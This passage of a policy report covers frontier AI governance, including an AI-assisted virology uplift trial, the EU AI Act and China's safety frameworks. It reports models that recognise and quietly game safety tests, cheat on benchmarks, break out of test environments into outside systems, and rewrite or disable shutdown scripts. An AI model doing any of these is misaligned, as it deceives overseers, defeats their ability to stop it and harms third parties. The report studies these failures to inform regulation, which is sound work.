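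The researchers decided before the trial that their main measure would be how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

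The interval is so wide because very few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

Other measures suggest that AI gave modest help. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and higher completion rates for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they chose in advance. It still makes a very large average effect on such tasks unlikely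 for the models and people in the trial.

The result also suggests that a model's score on a written test may not show how much it helps novices in practice. The participants could use OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed most experts on a written test of troubleshooting virology procedures. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often supplied incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to spot the mistakes. The developers had left special filters for dangerous requests off for the trial, so those filters do not explain the weak result.

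A regulator in late 2026 can use the trial as evidence that models with high biology scores did not turn novices into competent virologists in 2025, but not as evidence that current models are safe. The most advanced models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only in its last weeks, and OpenAI has since released far more capable ones. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, according to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In OpenAI's framework, that means the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. The rating may overstate the practical help a novice would get, as benchmarks did in 2025, but a trial of older models cannot establish that.

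The trial also left out trained biologists, who can judge a model's advice better than novices can. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate steps into one project, any of which might stop a real attacker. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Repeating the trial would help, but the first one took eight weeks in the laboratory and almost six more months to reach publication, long enough for newer models to appear.

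### Models that recognise tests

Testers can add harder tasks or recruit more people, but it is harder for them to correct for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. When AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Testers who rely on a model's own remarks would therefore miss most cases.

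The ability to recognise tests has also spread quickly between countries. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The finding came from Neo Research, whose examples included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

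Recognising a test can change how a model behaves in it, though it does not always do so. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, trained models such as o3 and o4-mini not to pursue hidden goals, and the rate of covert behaviour fell from around 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers also showed that recognising a test made the models behave better, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests, as The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought* explains. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) likewise reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of tests of model behaviour.

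A later OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5% of real ones.

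Results depended most on what a model thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it measured whether they respected warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material. A model with the second belief might mistake a genuine warning for a trick and ignore it. When Hsu and Arnesen then told models only that a test was under way, the results did not change significantly, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved them substantially in opposite directions. The study covers only six models, and its test situations only approximately match the real ones they are paired with.

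A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seems to contradict this finding, but the two may be compatible. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told the model that its environment belonged to a benchmark, and its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. However, the line also said that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", which hints at the purpose of the test as well as its existence. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

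OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) acknowledges that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make misbehaviour look rarer or more common than it is in real use. The company expects the problem to grow, because an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Models can recognise even a simulation based on real conversations as a test if its tools return inconsistent answers. OpenAI still uses fixed tests to compare models and find regressions. These comparisons are most reliable between models that recognise the test about equally often, but GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

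The same week, AISI published a related paper on catching misbehaviour while a model is in use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Monitoring after release is therefore an imperfect substitute for better tests.

Making tests more realistic can help, but it can also be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber test because real attackers have it, and some of the agents acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened its controls, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Outsiders can also examine the tests. In November, the research organisation Transluce agreed to place staff at OpenAI for six weeks to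 study how well the company's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

### What happens when a rule depends on a test result

A rule that takes effect at a certain test result is only as reliable as the test. Some companies have adopted such rules as if-then commitments, in which they promise to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability. Bengio and colleagues list xAI, which based its thresholds on public benchmark scores, and Magic, which also used benchmark scores.

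Suppose a law required special safeguards for every model with a 50% time horizon of 20 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's standard estimate of 11.3 hours. The same model would be covered if the law used the upper end of the confidence interval, 40 hours, or if METR left out the cheating attempts.

A simple calculation shows how often such a law would go wrong. Let $H$ be a model's true horizon, $M$ the measured one and $T$ the legal threshold. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution when counted in doublings, with standard deviation $s$, the chance that a model measures below the threshold is

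$$P(M < T) = \Phi\left(\frac{\log_2 T - \log_2 H}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An interval from 5 to 40 hours spans three doublings, which corresponds to an $s$ of about 0.77. A model with a true horizon of 30 hours would then escape the 20-hour rule about 22% of the time. A model with a true horizon of 14 hours, which the law was not meant to cover, would have a 25% chance of being caught by it.

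Lawmakers could lower the trigger to a measured 10 hours to be safe. The rule would then miss the 30-hour model only about 2% of the time, but it would cover the 14-hour model about 74% of the time. More testing could reduce both errors if they were random, but not if a model consistently underperformed because it misinterpreted the purpose of the test. If that halved the measured horizon on average, the original rule would miss the 30-hour model about 71% of the time, and repeating the test would only make the wrong result look more certain.

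Three doublings also correspond to about a year of progress if horizons double every four months. An authority cannot tell from a measurement this imprecise whether a model has already crossed the threshold or its successors will cross it in several months. A legislature that puts a test score into law therefore has to decide which end of the interval counts, how testers should treat cheating, and what applies once models become too capable for the test to measure.

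## The European Union: the AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The European Union avoided the problem with test scores by tying the strictest duties in its AI Act to the amount of computation used to train a model. A developer can estimate that amount before training begins, and the model's behavior cannot distort it. But the amount of computation is only loosely related to the harm the model could do.

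The Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states, including France, Germany and Italy, the three EU countries in the G7. It also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### From the 2021 proposal to the powers of 2026

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal set rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states added one during negotiations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages, as EEAS's *Safer and more transparent AI* explains.

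Bans on practices such as social scoring took effect first, in February 2025, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The duties on general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. That was more than five years after the Act was proposed. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

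Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on a panel of independent scientists to warn it about dangerous models during its year without enforcement powers. However, the Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, ten months into that year (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

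### How a model comes under the systemic-risk duties

The Act sets two levels of duty for general-purpose models. Every provider, meaning a company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name, must document the model, give information about it to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for weaknesses and misuse, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These extra duties apply even if the model is released under an open licence.

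The Act defines a systemic risk as a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission decides which models pose such a risk. The Commission measures computation in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers.

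The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and the model can produce language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition, even if its training took ten times that many operations, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Such capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve.

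The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate how much a model will use before the main training run starts. The Commission can therefore learn about a large model long before the public can use it. The notice must include the estimate and the method behind it. From these the Commission can learn how much computation the model will take, but not what it will be able to do.

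A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. Safeguards are not grounds for an exception, because the Commission considers that a highly capable model still poses systemic risks even with good safeguards, and that its provider has to keep assessing them.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The Act's criteria for designation include test results, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. These criteria suit agents better than the computing threshold does. The provider has to comply as soon as the Commission informs it of the decision and can ask for a reassessment after six months.

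### What the computing threshold counts

For a large language model of the usual design, the Commission accepts a simple approximation of training computation:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, the words or word fragments it trains on. The factor is six because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes the token and about four when the training program works out how to adjust the parameter.

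Take a model with 50 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

$$C \approx 6 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 4.5 \times 10^{24}$$

That is less than half the threshold, so the developer does not have to notify the Commission. The same model would exceed the threshold only if the developer trained it on more than 33 trillion tokens.

The developer could then let the finished model work longer on each problem. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or $10^{11}$ operations, so a 500-token answer takes about $5 \times 10^{13}$. If the model instead makes 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each and a program picks the best one, the answer takes about $10^{18}$ operations, or 20,000 times as many. This can make the model much better at hard problems, but its training computation is still $4.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations because no parameter has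 changed.

The legal threshold refers to computation used for training. The European Commission tells providers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it bases this on a passage in the Act about activities "prior to deployment". Its instructions for estimating the total do not mention computation during use. On the natural reading, the extra work in the example does not count.

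Some of the computation that teaches a model to reason does count toward the threshold. If a developer has a model generate private practice material and then uses it for training, the developer must count the computation used to generate all of the material, including any that is discarded. The 50-billion-parameter model would have to produce and learn from roughly 14 trillion tokens of such material to reach the threshold.

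Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, leaves a larger gap. The Commission does not require the developer to count the computation used to train the larger model, so a small model can acquire abilities that took far more than $10^{25}$ operations to create and still fall below that threshold. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer could honestly report $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations for a model whose true figure was $1.04 \times 10^{25}$.

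These gaps matter little for the largest developers, whose main models are far above the threshold, but more for efficient models that come close to the frontier with much less training. In principle, the Act's systemic-risk duties apply to any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its training computation. But until the Commission adopts other measures of capability, in practice training computation triggers the duty to notify. The developer of a very capable model below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission, so the Commission has to find the model itself.

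The threshold may also cover too many models. As chips improve, more developers will be able to afford $10^{25}$ operations for models that are no longer among the most advanced. These developers can ask for an exception, but the AI Office has to spend time on each request.

The Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. It is still a sensible first filter, because a developer can usually estimate it much more precisely than testers can measure a time horizon. But falling below the threshold does not show that a model is safe.

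### What the Code of Practice asks

The Act states the systemic-risk duties in a few lines, with little detail. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025, explains how a company can meet them. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

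Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework describing how it will manage severe risks, and applies it to each model. It has to consider at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines levels of capability in advance, tests the model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company has to add safeguards, hold back the model or withdraw it. Before putting a model on the market, the company also sends the AI Office a report on it.

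This turns the if-then commitments that companies had made voluntarily into a way of meeting a legal duty. It also brings back the problem of unreliable tests, because the EU can identify a large model without a test score, but nobody can decide whether its risks are acceptable without evidence about what it can do. The Code therefore asks companies to have outside experts evaluate their models as well, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The European Commission has said it will take into account that the market for such evaluators is still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent.

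The Code requires a company to state which attackers it intends to defend against, including its own employees and outside groups that do not work for a government. The company must then protect the model's parameters from these attackers. Anyone who stole the parameters could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The Code sets deadlines for a first report after a company learns of a serious incident:

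| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines are short enough for a regulator to warn other companies while an attack is still spreading. But they run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, so the report can come late if the company does not notice what its agents are doing.

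OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab48. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that signing does not protect a company that breaks the Act, and that a company that has not signed must show in another way that it meets the same duties.

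### What the 2026 Omnibus delayed

Companies and governments complained that they could not prepare in time for the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems. The rules cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have applied.

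The Omnibus postponed the rules for sensitive uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It gave companies that put AI in regulated products another year, until 2 August 2028. The requirements remained largely the same. However, someone treated unfairly by a hiring system in early 2027 will not yet have the protection they would have had under the original timetable.

The delay did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which already applied. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that it also did not change the Commission's powers to demand information from the providers of these models, evaluate the models and require changes. The Omnibus therefore weakens the EU's record on everyday uses of AI much more than its record on frontier models.

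The Omnibus also added a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the ban can cover a general image generator if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The ban addresses one of the market failures described in the *International AI Safety Report* and took effect about a year after the Omnibus was proposed.

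### Do the rules cover the capability?

The Act covers general-purpose models that companies put on the EU market, including the models inside agents. It is much less certain whether the Act covers a model that a company is still testing or using only for its own research.

The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for "research, development or prototyping activities" before putting them on the market. This exemption became important after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies.

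*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the exemption puts such tests beyond the Act's reach. However, a Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

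The official's reading would let the Commission act after an escape but would do much less to prevent one, because the company's precautions matter most while the test is running. People familiar with the Commission's thinking gave Bloomberg another argument, that such an incident could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The guidelines give some support to this wider view. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its main training run and treats everything the developer later builds from that run as the same model. If a company has released one version of a model and is testing a stronger version built from the same run, the duty to assess risks would seem to cover the version in testing too.

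That argument fails for a model from a new training run if the company has never released the model, and the guidelines offer no clear way to apply the Act's full duties to it. The Commission may receive a notice that the model exists, but a notice of its training computation is not a safety assessment. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation of the exemption.

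### Can the AI Office see it?

Unlike METR, which needs a company's invitation, the AI Office can require a provider to hand over documents and can fine one that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

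The Office first used its right to information within a month. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies.

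In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as the first test of enforcement. According to Constantin's account of the Euronews report, both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control of models, how well people can monitor them, and AI that improves AI.

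On 6 November the Office sent both companies more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said they had filed the incident reports that the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She added that the Commission had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, and that companies did not always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

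This is the best available evidence on how the reporting duty works in practice, and it is mixed. Companies did report, so the rule had some effect. But the AI Office could not tell from reports on separate events how common such events were or whether they were becoming more serious. Companies also cannot disclose information they do not have, even when the law requires disclosure.

The Office also has little means of checking what companies tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Such checks would matter most for models near the threshold, since developers currently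 do the calculation that determines whether they must notify the Commission.

### Can it act?

On paper, the Commission can go beyond asking questions and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. The detailed procedures for evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. However, companies do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission has to notice a problem and build a case while people may already be using the model.

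The maximum fine depends on which part of the Act a company breaks:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Prohibited practices, such as making non-consensual sexual images | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the lower maximum fine, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the higher one. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for failing to manage the risks of a frontier model, and up to €1.4 billion for a prohibited image generator. Once turnover exceeds €500 million, both maximum fines are a percentage of turnover.

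These are large sums even for leading developers, but the AI Office needs enough skilled people to prove a breach. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. She said that most people in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a slightly lower figure for the evaluation unit in July.

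About 40 people have to read companies' safety reports, follow up on incidents, judge requests for exceptions and evaluate models. Evaluations alone could occupy the whole team, since the UK's Zero Energy test took months of work. The research group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission is recruiting, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, but experts in testing frontier models are scarce.

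The scientific panel partly makes up for the shortage. Its 60 members include Yoshua Bengio and specialists in cyber risk, model evaluation and the measurement of computation. They serve for two years, and at most three may come from any country, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel can alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on how to test for them. But its members have other jobs, mostly at universities, so they cannot replace full-time investigators.

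By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly confirmed only that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Reports in October had called these requests an investigation, which overstated how far the case had progressed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Both had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

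Formal proceedings could also carry political risks. President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and both cases involve American companies. Virkkunen nevertheless said in AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Commission has the power to hold companies to that standard but has not yet shown that it will use that power.

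### Can the rules be revised in time?

One reading of the Act's record so far is that agents have overtaken it. Its main threshold is based on the computing power used to train a model, but much of an agent's ability comes from the tools and computing power it can use while working. Its duties depend on a company putting a model on the market, but the incidents of 2026 happened during tests. Soares reports that Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thinks those incidents showed that current safeguards are "entirely inadequate". His criticism is of AI safeguards in general, but the Act is the EU's main means of improving them.

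The other reading is that lawmakers expected the Act to become outdated and made it possible to update. *Article 51* directs the European Commission to change the computing threshold and add measures of capability when technology requires it. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a legal change it adopts itself under powers the original law gives it. The European Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object, and can extend that by another three, but they do not have to negotiate a new law.

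The Commission can revise its guidelines even more easily, and it has promised to do so when technology or experience requires it. The Code can also change without a new law, and the definition of high-impact capabilities changes with the most advanced models. According to Arab48, Virkkunen argues that the Act can keep up because it covers a model's entire life.

The second reading describes the legal text better, but the EU had not used its power to change the threshold, which was still $10^{25}$ operations in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force. The EU's fastest major change to the Act, the Omnibus, took eight months and mainly postponed duties. It shows that the EU can amend the law in months when there is enough political pressure.

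A delegated act could fix the most obvious weakness by making test results or the ability to work autonomously a second trigger for notification. Providers would then have to notify the Commission of capable models trained with fewer than $10^{25}$ operations. The Commission would face all the difficulties of writing a test score into law, but it could limit their effects by using the score only to require notification and closer review.

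Models in testing are harder to regulate. The Commission could issue new guidelines within months on the precautions it expects before a company tests a model capable of cyberattacks. But a company could challenge the Commission's interpretation of the Act in court, and a delegated act under Article 51 cannot change the research exemption. If the Court of Justice read the exemption broadly, the EU would have to amend the Act.

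## China: the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and binding rules on AI services

China, like the EU, regulates AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Its binding rules mostly concern what chatbots and image generators produce, and a company usually has to pass a government check before launching such a service. China has addressed the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control largely through non-binding guidance. The best-known example is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025.

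The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator for the internet, data and AI, writes most of the binding rules and also guided the work on the framework.

### What Framework 2.0 contains

Two organisations under the CAC released the framework on 15 September 2025: TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and the national computer emergency response centre. Research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei also contributed, as Sheehan and Singer report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). The framework is not binding, and companies face no penalty for disregarding it.

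The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 sorts nearly 30 risks into three categories. Inherent risks, such as invented answers or biased training data, come from the technology itself. Application risks, such as deepfakes, arise when people use or misuse it. Derivative risks are the wider effects of adoption, including job losses and heavy electricity use.

TC260 had released the first edition in September 2024. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, written for European standards bodies, describes derivative risks as a new category, while Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts three categories in both editions. The difference matters little, since the 2024 text had already briefly mentioned effects on employment and social order.

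A more useful addition was a method for grading risks. An assessor considers where people use the system, how capable it is and how widely they use it, then assigns one of five levels, from low to extremely serious. Under this method, a model that recommends films to a few thousand people should rank low, and the same model should rank far higher if a company lets it control a province's electricity supply. The EU's computing threshold doesn't distinguish between these uses because it is based on the computing used to train the model.

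However, the grading principles are too general to settle a disputed case, and a grade creates no legal duty. TC260 left each sector's regulators to adapt the principles. Ten days after the release, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading.

The framework pairs risks with technical countermeasures and gives more than 30 recommendations covering the stages of an AI system's life cycle. For example, it recommends that developers be able to return to an earlier version of a model and that operators keep logs. To reduce the risk from weapons, developers should, under the framework, train models without sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.

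Filtering of this kind has some experimental support, although Bengio and colleagues noted in late 2025 that training datasets are so large that developers can hardly be sure they have removed everything. Filtering also addresses only part of the danger TC260 describes. The drafters worry that terrorists could learn about weapons through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. A model can retrieve a document even if its developer kept it out of the training data.

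### Loss of control and open models

An appendix to Framework 2.0 lists principles for trustworthy AI, starting with human control. It calls for people to keep the final say at critical stages and for operators to have "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. According to Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered this attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes from the first edition.

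An emergency stop helps only if someone notices the problem in time and the agent cannot disable the switch. A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cited industry reports of models that kept working after a user ordered them to shut down, in some cases by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script.

Open-weight models are a bigger problem for China than for the United States because leading Chinese developers favour them. Sheehan and Singer call Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. These include a flaw in a popular base model spreading to the many products that other companies build on it, and criminals retraining an open model for their own purposes. To address the first, the framework proposes stronger assessment of how flaws spread, a response Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

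The technical options for controlling open models are poor in every country. Researchers have tried to make these models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues report that others can reverse this by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. Developers also cannot remotely shut down a copy on someone else's computer.

But open models can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to analyse the intrusion. The company said that more tightly restricted American models had been less useful, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A ban on powerful open models would have denied defenders this tool as well.

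### The 2026 edition

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, again during China's annual cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) describes it as an update that keeps the basic structure of classifying risks, responding with technical measures and adding broader governance.

The risk list now has a part on agents, and a separate appendix covers how to manage them. TC260 describes, for example, how an attacker could hijack the tools an agent relies on or plant false information in its memory. It also warns that an agent with a legitimate goal may attack a computer system without being told to, because the attack would help it finish the task.

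Without naming any company, TC260 mentions models that broke out of their test environments and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. This resembles what happened at Hugging Face two months earlier. TC260 also writes in the preface that AI shows signs of accelerating its own improvement, possibly beyond people's ability to foresee or control it.

Some entries reflect China's foreign policy as much as technical concerns. The list of inherent risks includes "individual countries" using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. A chip shortage could make Chinese systems less reliable, but that is a different kind of problem from an agent escaping its test environment.

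The third edition is still voluntary. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can nevertheless use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A Chinese company that needs the CAC's approval for its next product therefore has a reason to take it seriously. It is unclear how strong that reason is, because nobody has published figures on how many companies follow the framework.

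### Four sets of binding rules

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They cover services that companies offer to the public in China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost every public chatbot, the company must complete a security assessment and file details with the CAC.

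The company tests its own model and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, and officials there and in Beijing review them. A TC260 document from 2024 indicates what they look for. A company had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer.

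The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard, has covered the same topics since 1 November 2025. In a note to their English version, the translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology question whether officials can enforce its stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

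The *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies must add a visible or audible label where content could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about content that appears to come from AI. Bengio and colleagues found that fairly simple processing can remove or forge such marks, so the labels are less effective when users are dishonest.

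China also amended its Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. It sets no specific duty for AI developers, so its practical importance depends on the rules agencies write under it. The amendment also raised the fines for breaching the law's general security duties, which apply to companies that operate networks, whether or not they use AI.

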